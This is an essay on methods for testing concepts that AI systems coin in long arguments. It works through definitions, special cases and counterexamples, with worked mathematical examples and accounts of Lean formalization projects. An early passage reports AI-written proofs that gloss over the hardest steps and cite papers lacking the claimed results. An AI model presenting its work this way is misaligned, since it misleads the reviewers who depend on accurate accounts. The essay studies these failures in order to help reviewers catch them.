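# Testing a concept coined by an AI through special cases, predictions and counterexamples

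## What a reviewer can test without learning the concept

A coined concept is one that an AI system introduces, names and reasons with, and that the person reviewing the argument has not learned. When people coined concepts, readers could usually turn to a textbook, a course or the author for help. AI systems now produce long arguments, some based on definitions the systems invented, much faster than such help can become available. A reviewer may have to judge hundreds of pages that centre on an unfamiliar term, without the time or training to master it. The reviewer can still test the concept by checking what it implies in cases they already understand.

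Mathematics offers the best-documented cases. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with code in Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every inference in proofs written as code. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, which no human has read through, as McBurnett reports in *After the heroes* (2026). A team at Anthropic soon cut the code to about 300,000 lines, and a mathematician at Arizona State, with Claude drafting, produced a more approachable 73-page account that marks the steps taken on trust. Arguments about less famous questions may not get that kind of attention.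 Journal editors already receive more AI proofs than they can vet, Scientific American reports, and Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes people who submit AI proofs to a public database of problems while saying they aren't qualified to check them.

Proper refereeing takes a lot of expert time. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions nobody had published. They brought some thirty experts to Harvard for two days to grade the thirty-nine answers, each at most twelve pages long. Skimming is a poor substitute, because the experts repeatedly found that the AI systems had worked out the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the result. Tao adds that human authors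 tend to leave traces where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and that a polished AI text may lack them. How a text reads is therefore a bad guide to where its problems are. A new term can make them even harder to find, because a single word may replace the difficult step.

### Three questions that are easily run together

A reviewer who asks whether a coined concept "is all right" may be asking whether it is well defined, whether it fits what people already know, or whether the argument that uses it is sound. A concept is well defined if its definition settles what falls under it or what value it takes, and the argument is sound if its conclusion follows. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others.

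The "Goedecke set" passes the first test but gives a reviewer almost nothing to check with the others. The software engineer Sean Goedecke coined it in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (2026) for the natural numbers whose digits add up to a prime. The number 23 belongs to it, since 2 + 3 = 5, and 22 does not, since 2 + 2 = 4. Anyone can check whether a given number belongs. But there is no body of knowledge that the set ought to agree with, and no argument needs it. Goedecke coined it to make that point.

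When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from the definitions as written, but Lean does not check whether those definitions mean what mathematicians mean by the same words. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that no one had yet confirmed that the release's formalized problem statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena found that still nobody had systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs before a reader can rely on it. The Riemann proof was in a better position because its final theorem uses the definition of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), also records that the proof's final statements matched the library's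 reference versions.

Clear terms do not fix a bad argument either. In the same November, Alessandro Masullo published a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 940 pages long and written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements false as printed and showed that the whole claim rested on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the proof assumed what it set out to prove.

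### Black-box tests

A black-box test checks what a concept yields in chosen cases without examining why. The term comes from engineering, where a programmer can feed a program inputs and compare the outputs with known answers without reading its code. The same approach can work for a concept. A puzzle in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) illustrates this well, though the paper uses it for a different purpose.

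If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, dominoes that each cover two adjacent squares cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. Every domino covers one dark and one light square, but the two missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Trying out placements would not prove that a covering is impossible, because each failure rules out only one arrangement.

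Now suppose that an AI system had solved the puzzle by coining a "balance", defined as the difference between the numbers of dark and light squares, and had asserted that dominoes can never cover a board whose balance differs from zero. A reviewer who did not see why this should be so could still try it:

- The full chessboard has balance zero, and dominoes laid in rows cover it.
- A two-by-two board without two opposite corners has balance two. The two squares left touch only at a point, and no domino covers them.
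- Two single squares of opposite colours, set well apart, have balance zero, and no domino covers them either.

All three cases agree with the assertion. The third also shows that a balance of zero does not guarantee a covering, although a reader might well misread the assertion as saying that it does. If the AI system's argument relied on such a guarantee, the reviewer would have caught the mistake in under a minute. The reviewer would also have learned something about the concept, though they would still understand it far less well than a person who could have invented it.

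Asvin G. argues that a calculation of this kind can be informative even though its result was fixed before anyone carried it out, because the uncertainty is about the general claim rather than the special case. To use illustrative figures, checking a well-chosen case might raise a mathematician's confidence in a conjecture from 50% to 95%, while a badly chosen case may barely change it. The two-by-two board is a weak test of the balance because almost any sensible idea would give the right answer on so small a board.

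Researchers are beginning to automate such tests. *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (2026) reports that when an AI system translates an existing theory into a proof assistant, writing good definitions is one of the steps where it fails most often. The paper proposes stating a small set of basic properties that each candidate definition should satisfy, and revising or replacing the definition if a judge predicts that it is incompatible with them. A human reviewer can also write a short list of properties that the concept must have, separate from its definition. Mathematicians and engineers would call this list a specification.

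The order of the tests matters because a later test means little if an earlier one fails. The reviewer first fixes the definition in writing, so that it can't change partway through the work, and checks that something satisfies it. If nothing does, every general statement about the concept is vacuously true, because no case exists that could contradict it. Next, the reviewer applies the concept to special cases, which are situations people already understand, and checks that it gives the known answers. The reviewer then checks limiting cases, in which some quantity goes to zero, infinity or another extreme, along with symmetries and units. A concept that passes these tests should also yield predictions that could turn out false and withstand a deliberate search for counterexamples. Some concepts, such as a pattern of activity inside a neural network, have no written definition, so the reviewer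 has to adapt the tests to them.

After testing the concept, the reviewer examines the argument that uses it. The reviewer asks how much the passed tests prove and whether the argument would fail without the concept. The reviewer also checks whether the reasoning holds at the steps that don't depend on a definition, and considers what a proof assistant's approval adds.

### Whether AI systems create concepts that matter

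These tests can show that a concept is broken but not that it is important, and nobody has a good test for importance. Models write many local definitions because any long argument needs names for its intermediate objects, and most of those names have no use outside the argument. Concepts that other people adopt and build on are much rarer. In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (30 November 2026), Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues find that AI has not yet autonomously produced a concept as clear and significant as a group (the algebraic structure behind symmetry) or homology (an algebraic way of detecting holes in a shape). They say AI's greatest successes have been solutions to problems that people had already posed.

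That is a judgement by informed people, not a measurement. Abouzaid and colleagues said in June that they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure how well AI systems produce useful definitions. They therefore restricted their benchmark to proofs, though they consider finding the right definitions at least as important as proving things.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) list ten criteria for a system that discovers mathematics on its own. It should propose new definitions, pick out a few as interesting and give reasons for the choice, and some independent standard should confirm that it chose well. One reason they would accept is compression, or how much the new definition shortens existing proofs, which a program can count. Asvin G. thinks compression misses what matters most. In Asvin G.'s essay, a good concept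 packs many steps into one, breaks a hard problem into parts that people can check, serves a whole family of problems, carries over to other fields, and opens questions that nobody could have asked before. Compression captures little of the last. A reviewer can look for the first two inside a single argument, but the other three appear only in later work by other people.

Publications since June have not closed the gap. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (July 2026) warns that formal validity does not show that a statement is useful or new. *Definition Grounding* would check properties that help catch faulty versions of known definitions, but a definition with no faults may still be pointless.

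The lack of a great AI-made concept is also weaker evidence than it looks. Euler put forward his formula for polyhedra in 1758, and Poincaré proved the corrected version in 1895, so the ideas that became homology took well over a century to develop. Goedecke thinks it takes years or decades of hard work to tell which concepts matter, and finds it unclear whether current models fail to generate new ideas. Asvin G. was firmer, writing that the systems of the time could not create a new concept in the middle of a problem. But in the same essay, Asvin G. also wrote that AI could not yet prove deep theorems, which is no longer true. So few people have digested the Riemann proof that it is hard to say whether any idea in it will outlast the proof itself. McBurnett reports that Alpöge thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts for the subject.

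A reviewer has no score or track record that would justify taking a coined concept on trust, but also no reason to dismiss one because a machine made it. A local definition only has to serve its purpose in the argument, and doesn't have to rival the concept of a group.

### An invented example: the spread number

Suppose an AI system writes a long report on the supply risks of a manufacturer that buys from several suppliers and receives goods through several ports. The system coins the term "spread number" for the number of suppliers over which the orders are effectively spread. A firm that places 98% of its orders with one supplier and 1% with each of two others does not effectively have three suppliers. The case and the name are invented, but ecologists and economists use the same formula under other names. The reviewer in this example has never seen it.

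A distribution p is a list of shares that add up to one. To get the spread number S, square each share, add up the squares and divide one by the result:

S = 1/Σp²

With shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the squares are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/16. They add up to 3/8, so the spread number is 8/3, or about 2.67. The orders are spread over somewhat fewer than three suppliers.

The system's argument relies on three claims about this number:

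1. If there are k equal shares, the spread number is k.
2. The spread numbers of independent distributions multiply. If an order's supplier gives no information about its port, and the spread numbers are 4 for suppliers and 3 for ports, then the spread number for combinations of supplier and port is 12.
3. A chain rule holds, whether or not the two are independent: log S(X,Y) = log S(X) + the average of log S(Y given X).

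In the third claim, X is the supplier, Y is the port, and S(X,Y) is the spread number of the supplier-port combinations. For the last term, the spread number of the ports is computed separately for each supplier's orders, and the logarithms of these numbers are averaged, weighted by the suppliers' shares. The system uses this rule to divide the firm's total spread into a part from having several suppliers and a part from each supplier's use of several ports. Its advice on where to spend money follows from that division.

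The exponential of Shannon entropy is a rival to the spread number, meaning a different concept that has passed the same tests so far. Entropy, H = −Σp log p, measures the average uncertainty about which item a random draw from the distribution will produce. It is zero when one item has the whole share and largest when all the shares are equal.

The exponential of this uncertainty, measured with natural logarithms, is an effective number of items. For shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the entropy is about 1.04 and its exponential is about 2.83, while the spread number is about 2.67. Both 2.83 and 2.67 are plausible values for the firm's effective number of suppliers, and the AI system gives no reason for squaring the shares instead of taking their logarithms.

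## Fixing the definition and checking that it is not empty

Testing a concept helps a reviewer judge an argument only if the argument uses that same concept. In a long text, the meaning of a term can change without anyone noticing. Suppose the supply-risk report bases its shares on the number of orders in one chapter and on the money spent in another. A firm that places half its orders with one supplier and a quarter with each of two others has a spread number of 2.67. But if 98% of the money goes to the first supplier and 1% to each of the others, the same formula gives 1.04. Both chapters use the same name and formula, and both calculations are correct. The reviewer therefore begins by copying out the definition and noting what every symbol stands for, then compares each later use of the term with that copy.

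### Two demands on a definition

Logicians usually expect a definition of a new term to meet two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) states exactly. Let L be the language and background theory without the new term, and L⁺ the same with the term and its definition added.

- Eliminability: for every sentence A of L⁺ there is a sentence B of L such that L⁺ proves that A and B are equivalent. A reader can always translate the new term away.
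- Conservativeness: if L⁺ proves a sentence of L, then L already proves it. A definition may make a proof shorter, but it yields no new conclusions about anything else.

The formula for the spread number meets both. "The spread number is above 2" translates into "the squared shares add up to less than 1/2". The formula always gives exactly one value, because shares that add up to one cannot all be zero, so it never divides by zero. Anyone who defines a named object or a function has to show that there is exactly one such object, or exactly one value for each input.

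Even a short definition can fail. The encyclopedia gives an example that calls x a G when x is greater than y and less than 10, but leaves y undefined. If y is 4, the number 5 is a G, and if y is 6, it isn't, so adding the definition to ordinary arithmetic leads to a contradiction. In a text with hundreds of local symbols, it is easy to miss one that has lost its meaning.

The logician Arthur Prior invented the best-known example of a term that is not conservative. In 1960 he introduced "tonk", a connective like "and" or "or", to attack the idea that one can give a word a meaning simply by laying down rules for using it in arguments. Tonk has two rules. From any sentence A, one may infer "A tonk B", whatever B is. From "A tonk B", one may infer B. Two lines are then enough to prove anything:

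1. Two plus two is four, so two plus two is four tonk the firm has a thousand suppliers.
2. Two plus two is four tonk the firm has a thousand suppliers, so the firm has a thousand suppliers.

Each line follows a rule that looks familiar, since the first rule resembles one for "or" and the second resembles one for "and". The conclusion does not contain the word "tonk", so a reader who saw only the conclusion would not know that the proof had used it.

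Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that rules can introduce a connective only if adding them is conservative. Tonk fails this test because it lets us prove that the firm has a thousand suppliers, which we could not prove before. The encyclopedia entry *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic* describes Belnap as equating a connective's existence with conservativeness, and notes problems with treating that condition as sufficient. Romero Rodríguez points out that the collapse also requires a transitive notion of consequence, which allows inferences to be chained, and that Belnap already saw that tonk's rules might suit other notions. *Talking with Tonkers* disputes the usual view that tonk shows that not every set of rules can give an expression a meaning. A reviewer doesn't need to settle this debate, because long arguments do chain their inferences.

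An AI system is much more likely to write "let the spread number be the quantity with the following properties" and then list them than to coin tonk. Such a list is an implicit definition, and the traditional account holds it to the same two conditions. Alessandro Padoa gave a simple test in 1900: if two different things satisfy the list, it does not fix its term. Suppose the list for the spread number had only two properties, that k equal shares give k and that the values for independent distributions multiply. Both 1/Σp² and the exponential of Shannon entropy have these properties, but they can differ when the shares are unequal, so the list does not fix the value.

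A definition can also bring in an assumption. Hume's Principle holds that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs can be paired off with the Gs. Adding it to second-order logic lets one prove for every n that at least n objects exist, so it is not conservative, even though it looks like a harmless explanation of "the number of". Some philosophers accept this because the principle lets them derive all of arithmetic. George Boolos showed the danger by giving a principle of the same kind that is consistent by itself but contradicts Hume's. Conservative definitions never contradict each other in this way.

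The reviewer of the supply-risk report can avoid these difficulties by keeping only the formula 1/Σp² in the definition. The system's three claims, about equal shares, independent distributions and the chain rule, may then still turn out false. If the reviewer made them part of the definition, he or she would be assuming what ought to be shown.

Cases at the edge of a definition also need a decision. Mathematicians usually refuse to divide by zero, but in formal work it is often simpler to stipulate that the result is zero. This is harmless until someone mistakes a consequence of the stipulation for a substantive finding. For example, the stipulation makes "there are unequal numbers x and y and a number z with x/z = y/z" true, as the encyclopedia notes, but only because z may be zero. In the supply-risk report, a supplier with no orders has no distribution over ports, so it has no port spread.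 The chain rule gives that supplier a weight of zero, so any stipulated value will work there. However, a sentence about the supplier with the lowest port spread might only reflect the stipulated value.

### Definition pinning in an automatic verifier

An automatic proof checker can do this as a routine first step. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof as small blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary mathematical English. The model then checks the blocks one at a time. For research-level proofs, its instructions begin with "definition pinning". The model lists every nontrivial term in a block and must find a definition for each, either in the text or in a credible outside source, which it must quote. It checks the cited theorems and looks for a counterexample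 only after this step.

The instructions tell the model to pin down "the mathematical OBJECT, not its name", and not to treat unusual notation as an error. If one coherent reading makes every use of a term correct, the model must adopt it. It may report an ambiguity only if a step that the proof needs fails under every reasonable reading. A separate check compares the rewritten proof with the original to find missing definitions and names that the rewriting has softened. Without this check, a rewriting model might replace a strange term with a familiar one and so hide what needed checking.

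The first step is harder for a coined concept because no textbook defines it, so the definition has to come from the text. Under the instructions, consistent, unambiguous usage also counts as a definition, which is reasonable for a standard term that the writer forgot to introduce. But a reviewer who has never seen a coined concept has little to judge its usage by, so it is better to require an explicit definition.

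Barkallah and colleagues tested the verifier on sixteen of the AI-written solutions from the First Proof benchmark, in which expert referees identified 24 errors. In one solution, about operator algebras, the referees objected to an incorrect and imprecise definition of an established notion. A single run of the verifier found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its reports were right. A model that read each proof whole found 54%, and 76% of its reports were right. Both were instructed to pin definitions, so the difference measures the value of dividing the proof into blocks, and nobody has yet measured what pinning adds by itself.

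Using a formal language does not remove the need to fix the definition. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) studied systems that translate informal mathematics into Lean and other proof assistants. One of its checks, "grounding", requires every symbol to denote either a concept from the source or a definition from the library. Reflexion, an older method that repeatedly revises a draft after feedback, produced output that Lean accepted for about 96% of the problems in a collection of competition mathematics. Only 75% of the outputs were both accepted by Lean and judged faithful to the original by an AI model. For roughly one problem in five, Lean accepted a translation that the AI model judged to have changed the meaning.

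Xu and colleagues also show that repair can damage a definition. If a check wrongly rejects a correct translation, the system revises the translation and may change its meaning. In their experiments, rules that favour progress with the proof assistant made this worse, because they allowed changes that the AI judges had already flagged. A reviewer should therefore treat any repaired definition as new and run the earlier tests again.

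### One thing inside, one thing outside

Once the definition is fixed, the reviewer asks for one example that satisfies it and one that doesn't. Two bad definitions based on the spread number show why both examples are necessary. For a firm with k suppliers, the spread number ranges from 1, when one supplier provides everything, to k, when the shares are equal.

Suppose the report calls a firm "fully diversified" if its spread number exceeds its number of suppliers. No firm qualifies, so one can prove both that every fully diversified firm survives the loss of its largest supplier and that every fully diversified firm goes bankrupt within a year. Both statements are vacuously true, and a proof assistant would accept them. Engineers who verify hardware have tools that search for such vacuous results. If the report instead calls a firm "diversified" when its spread number is at least 1, every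 firm qualifies, and advice to become diversified is pointless. Asking for one firm that meets the definition and one that doesn't would reveal both kinds of problem.

Some definitions pass both requests and are still almost empty. Consider functions on the number line that satisfy

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^a

for some constant C. With a between 0 and 1 this is a useful condition, which limits how fast a function can change. The square root of x, for x of zero or more, satisfies it with a = 1/2 and C = 1, and every straight line satisfies it with a = 1. For points close together, a larger a makes the condition stricter. An AI system might naturally take the next step, coin a name for the functions with a > 1, and develop their theory. Every such function is infinitely differentiable, the product of two of them is another, and each one attains a maximum. All of this is true, because every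 such function is constant.

The reason is that a function has to get from one point to another through all the points between. Take a = 2 and C = 1, and compare f(0) with f(1). The condition applied directly allows a difference of at most 1. But one can also go from 0 to 1 in ten steps of length 1/10. Each step then changes f by at most 1/100, so the total change is at most 1/10. A thousand steps bring the limit down to 1/1000. In general, n equal steps between x and y give

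|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ n · C(|x − y|/n)^a = C|x − y|^a · n^(1−a).

When a is greater than 1, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as n grows, so f(x) and f(y) are equal.

The constant function f(x) = 5 belongs to the class and f(x) = x does not, so the definition has both an example and a non-example. Looking for a less trivial example, here any function that is not constant, is more informative. Sloped lines, parabolas and sine waves all fail, and after a few such failures the reviewer should suspect that the class contains only constant functions.

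The written definition also has to include the domain, because the same inequality gives a nearly empty theory on the line and a large class of functions on the whole numbers. The whole numbers have no intermediate points, and two different numbers are at least 1 apart, so every bounded function satisfies the condition for a large enough C, including one that alternates between 0 and 1.

### A formalization without an example

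*The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, October 2026) is about positive quaternionic Kähler manifolds, a family of curved spaces with a rigid structure based on the quaternions. The only known complete examples are the Wolf spaces, which are highly symmetric, and the conjecture is that there are no others. Earlier work had settled the conjecture up to dimension 16, and the new proof reaches 56. The paper counts four ordinary dimensions as one, so in its count these are dimensions 4 and 14. The four mathematicians used AI models extensively, checked the arguments themselves, and had AI agents write a partial version of the proof in Lean as an additional check.

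These geometric concepts are decades old, so they are not coined, but their Lean definitions were new because Mathlib still lacks much of the geometry. The code has about 240,000 lines and about 500 definitions. The authors asked GPT-6-Astra to review a sample of 50 definitions, and it marked seven as needing deep review. From this they estimate that 40 to 50 of the full set would take significant work to verify. Scaling seven in 50 up to 500 gives about 70, and a sample that small is compatible with anything from roughly 35 to 130.

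The Lean theorem establishes that every such space in dimensions 1 to 14 is symmetric, assuming up to 17 results from the literature. It leaves out the final step of matching the symmetric spaces with Wolf's list. The formalization therefore did not need to construct the Wolf spaces, but it also contains no example of a space that satisfies its definitions.

They identify two ways in which the theorem could be vacuous. First, the geometric definitions might be unsatisfiable as written in Lean, so that the theorem applies to no space. One wrong condition could exclude every Wolf space without causing an error in Lean. Second, the theorem assumes results from the literature, and one of them might be false as written in Lean, in which case that assumption could never hold. A formal example would show that the definitions can be satisfied, but finding a false assumption requires proving the assumed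 results or testing them against known spaces.

The authors' most thorough check was an adversarial audit, done when the code relied on 48 inputs from the literature. A GPT-6-Astra agent spent several hours trying either to prove the conjecture in dimension 15, which the authors believed to be out of reach, or to find a counterexample to one of the inputs. The first goal tested the foundations, because bad ones make theorems too easy to prove. If no space satisfied the definitions, the theorem would hold in every dimension, including 15. A false input might also let the agent prove more than it should.

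The agent did not prove the dimension 15 case, but by searching for counterexamples it found two inputs that were wrong. One was a Lean version that matched the literature, where the published statement was false, and the other was a Lean version that did not match its source. The authors quickly repaired both. They add that neither error would have led easily to a formal contradiction. The agent's failure in dimension 15 should therefore not be given too much weight, because an agent can fail to exploit a false assumption.

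The other five checks differ a good deal in what they are worth:

- During development, the agents that wrote the code regularly audited new parts of it, including their meaning. This is a cheap way to catch slips, but an agent that has misunderstood a concept may well misunderstand it again when it reviews its own work.
- After the audit, the authors removed inputs by having them proved in Lean, which brought the number from 48 down to 17. A formal proof is strong evidence that an input is true as written. It doesn't show that the input matches the published result, and it may itself rely on one of the remaining inputs.
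- The Lean proof follows the general strategy of the informal one. The authors would expect wrong definitions to push the two apart. But they modelled the Lean proof on informal proofs, so some of the resemblance is there by design, and in places the Lean version proves weaker or different intermediate results.
- The authors read the formal statements of the main results and spot-checked the inputs, and found nothing further. Of the six checks, this is the only one in which people read the Lean text directly. It did not cover all 500 definitions.
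- An automated comparison with the nearly finished manuscript found small errors in the manuscript. That would be surprising if the Lean code had no real content. Still, much of the proof is algebra, and the algebra could be correct even if the geometric definitions applied to nothing.

Daura Serrano and colleagues consider an undetected error possible, but no more likely than an error in their informal proof. That seems fair, though the evidence is mostly indirect signs and the work of closely related AI models. A Wolf space built in Lean would be direct evidence, and someone could check it without reading the rest of the proof. It would need a proof that it meets every geometric condition of the theorem, and would settle the matter only for its own dimension. The authors want to construct the Wolf spaces up to dimension 14 and rank this above removing more of the inputs, but expect slow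 progress.

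## Comparing the concept with known special cases

A definition that fits some things and excludes others can still give wrong answers. To check for this, the reviewer lists a few cases whose answers people know without the concept, writes those answers down, then works out what the concept gives and compares the two. The reviewer has to write the known answers down first because it is easy to justify an unfamiliar number after seeing it. A reviewer who reads that a firm has a spread number of 2.67 will probably find it reasonable, but might have found 2.2 reasonable too.

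A coined concept doesn't have textbook answers to check it against, as an established one does, but its name and the claims about it usually imply some answers. For example, if a quantity is meant to be the effective number of suppliers a firm orders from, it must equal four when four suppliers have equal shares of the orders, whatever the formula.

### Choosing the cases

The smallest cases are a good place to start because the reviewer can work them out by hand and writers often forget them. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a paper on AI systems that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean, describes a hypothetical system that changes "odd" to "prime". Lean accepts the result, which is a valid statement about primes instead of odd numbers. Testing the translated concept on the numbers from 3 to 8 would not reveal the error, since 3, 5 and 7 are both odd and prime, and 4, 6 and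 8 are neither. The error shows up at 1, which is odd but not prime, and at 2, which is prime but not odd.

If a concept is supposed to unify several fields, the reviewer needs a case from each. Ecologists use the spread number's formula to count the effective number of species in a community, and machine-learning researchers have borrowed such formulas to measure the diversity of data. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out that these formulas ignore similarity between species. Four equally common species count as four even if they are nearly identical. An ecologist may accept that, but four near-copies of one photograph should not count as four different pictures. The supply-risk report has the same problem if its four suppliers are brokers who all buy from one factory. The spread number is four, but a fire at that factory would stop all deliveries, so the reviewer would have to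 ask for shares by factory.

The known answer in at least one special case should be "no", "none" or "not at all". Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, used such a case to criticize a popular measure of similarity between ecological communities. The measure divides the average diversity within the communities by the diversity of all of them pooled, using whichever diversity index the ecologist prefers. Identical communities score 1, as they should. Jost then imagined 50 equally common bird species in Costa Rica and 50 others in Indonesia, with none in common. If diversity is simply the number of species, the score is 50/100, or 0.5, which is the lowest possible for two communities of equal weight. With Shannon entropy it is 0.85. With the Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σp², it is 0.99, almost the same as for identical communities.

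The fault also affected results from real data. In a South American rain forest, butterfly species were on average more than 30 times as common in their preferred layer (canopy or understory) as in the other. Yet the measure based on the Gini–Simpson index gave a similarity of 95% between the two layers. Jost fixed this by converting each index into an effective number of species before dividing. The similarity is then 0.5 for the birds with all three indices, and 0.59 for the butterflies.

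A very small version of the bird case would not have revealed the fault. If each place has a single species, and the two species differ, both entropy and the Gini–Simpson index are zero within each place, so the score is zero and looks right. With two species in each place, the score is 0.5 using entropy and 0.67 using the Gini–Simpson index, and both scores rise as species are added. A reviewer should therefore try both the smallest "no" case and one of about the size that the argument deals with.

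### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged people to use a computer to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He thought it might be his most important theorem. Other mathematicians would use it without reading the proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed for a long time. The slides *Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Commelin, 2023) report that about fifteen people took six months to verify in Lean the part that had worried Scholze. The rest took another year, and the project finished on 14 July 2022.

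The theorem is that certain Ext groups are zero. Roughly, Ext¹(A, B) records the ways of building a larger group that contains B and becomes A when B is divided out. Let Z/n be the integers modulo n, like the hours on a clock with n hours. Two copies of Z/2 can form either Z/4 or the group of pairs of elements of Z/2, added entry by entry. There are no other ways to combine them, so Ext¹(Z/2, Z/2) has two elements.

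It is easy to prove that something is zero if one has defined it as zero. Lean would have accepted such a proof, and the final statement would have looked exactly the same. Johan Commelin, who led the project with Adam Topaz, raised this problem at a symposium in 2022, saying that the team could have done it out of malice or by a stupid mistake (quoted in DeDeo, 2023, *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience*). Checking for this by reading all the definitions was impractical, because the theorem depends on several thousand of them, most from Lean's library (Commelin and Topaz, 2023, *Abstraction Boundaries and Spec Driven Development in Pure Mathematics*).

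Four days after the liquid tensor experiment finished, Commelin and Topaz discussed how to collect evidence that they had verified what they said they had. Commelin (2022) writes in *examples*, a thread in the project's chat archive, that he first thought of moving all the relevant definitions into a separate place, but this quickly became messy. Topaz suggested a folder of examples instead. The folder has five short files, one for each main ingredient of the theorem, and the Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* explains them to readers with little experience of Lean.

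The file on Ext contains what the tour calls the first exercise in the book:

Ext¹(Z/n, Z/n) ≅ Z/n for n ≠ 0.

The symbol ≅ means that the two groups have the same structure. If Ext were always zero, the formula would fail for every n from 2 up. It would still hold for n = 1, because Z/1 has only one element and both sides are zero, so testing only that case could not rule out that Ext is always zero. The formula excludes n = 0 because Z/0 is the group of all integers, for which Ext¹ is zero.

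This exercise could not have caught every way of making the theorem trivial, because it concerns ordinary groups. The theorem is about "condensed" abelian groups, which Clausen and Scholze introduced more recently to use in place of groups with a topology. If a mistake had made every condensed group trivial, Ext between them would be zero even if Ext were defined correctly. The file on p-Banach spaces (the spaces called V in the theorem) helps rule this out. It shows that the condensed group made from such a space consists of the continuous functions into that space, and it gives a concrete space of sequences as an example.

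The Ext file also contains a proof of a more abstract property, universality, which together with the known value of Ext⁰ determines Ext completely. This is the stronger check for an expert, but understanding it requires knowing what a δ-functor is, and that definition is itself part of the project. The exercise about Z/n proves less, but many more readers can understand it.

### Inference to the best explanation

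Commelin and Topaz treat the examples as evidence that the definitions are right, not as proof. They call this reasoning abductive, or inference to the best explanation. If an object behaves like Ext in every case that people try, the simplest explanation is that it is Ext. They argue that mathematicians already reason this way about proofs, for instance when a claim holds up in well-chosen examples or when experts accept it. In a formal project, Lean checks the proof, so only the definitions depend on this reasoning, and much less has to be taken on trust.

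I expect most readers to find this convincing for Ext, but part of the support comes from outside the folder. Commelin and Topaz say that disastrous definitions are rare in practice because an honest mathematician who writes a formal proof is guided by a mental picture of the objects. A reviewer has less reason to assume this when an AI system wrote the definitions, and so has to rely more on the examples.

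Scholze's confidence came instead from watching the team translate his manuscript line by line and catch small slips, which changed his mind about the argument. After the project ended, he said that checking all the definitions was not feasible, and that a person can more easily be convinced that an argument contains enough ideas for a proof. The second half of the project added nothing to his confidence, which he already put at 100%. A reviewer who receives a finished argument from an AI system has not watched anyone write it, so they mostly can't gain confidence in the same way.

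### Keeping the specification apart from the definition

The examples folder serves as a specification, and Commelin and Topaz had also used specifications during the project. They wrote down how Ext should behave while its definition was still a placeholder, so other contributors could use those properties immediately. Later they had to redefine Ext to cover complexes as well, which are sequences of groups linked by maps. Results that relied only on the listed properties could still work after the change, and Lean flagged the results that broke.

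A reviewer benefits in a similar way. If the AI system revises its definition after an objection, the reviewer can test the new definition against the same list of cases. A list based on the definition would change with each revision, so it couldn't serve as a test.

One specification can allow several definitions. *Redoing definitions in the Lean Mathematical Library* (Baanen, 2025) gives the example of the real numbers, which mathematicians can construct from sequences or from cuts in the rational numbers, or describe as the only number system with certain properties. These definitions all lead to the same numbers, so mathematicians can use whichever is most convenient. The definitions of the spread number that pass its tests do not agree with each other, so choosing between them is not just a matter of convenience.

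### The spread number in known cases

Four equal shares have squares of 1/16 each, which add up to 1/4, so the spread number is 4. Their entropy is log 4, so the exponential of the entropy is also 4. If one supplier has all the orders, both formulas give 1. The table adds four other candidates and three firms with unequal shares. In the last column, one supplier has half the orders and nine others have 1/18 each.

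| Candidate | Four equal shares | One share | 98%, 1%, 1% | ½, ¼, ¼ | ½ and nine of 1/18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | 4 | 1 | close to 1 | none | none |
| Number of suppliers | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Exponential of entropy | 4 | 1 | 1.12 | 2.83 | 6 |
| Spread number | 4 | 1 | 1.04 | 2.67 | 3.6 |
| 1 / largest share | 4 | 1 | 1.02 | 2 | 2 |
| Entropy | 1.39 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.04 | 1.79 |
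| 1 − Σp² | 0.75 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The known cases rule out three candidates. Entropy and 1 − Σp² give the wrong answer for four equal shares, so neither can be an effective number of suppliers as it stands. The plain number of suppliers gives the wrong answer for the firm that places 98% of its orders with one supplier. The three remaining candidates disagree about the last two firms. For shares of ½, ¼ and ¼, two of them give 2.67 and 2.83, and there is no known answer to decide between these because we can only expect a number between one and three. For the last firm, the same two formulas give 3.6 and 6, which could easily lead to different advice.

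The number of suppliers and the three remaining candidates belong to one family. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and Evenness*, described a continuum of diversity measures that estimate the effective number of species and differ only in how far they include or ignore the rarer ones. Ecologists now call them Hill numbers. The Hill number of order q is

D_q = (Σp^q)^(1/(1−q)).

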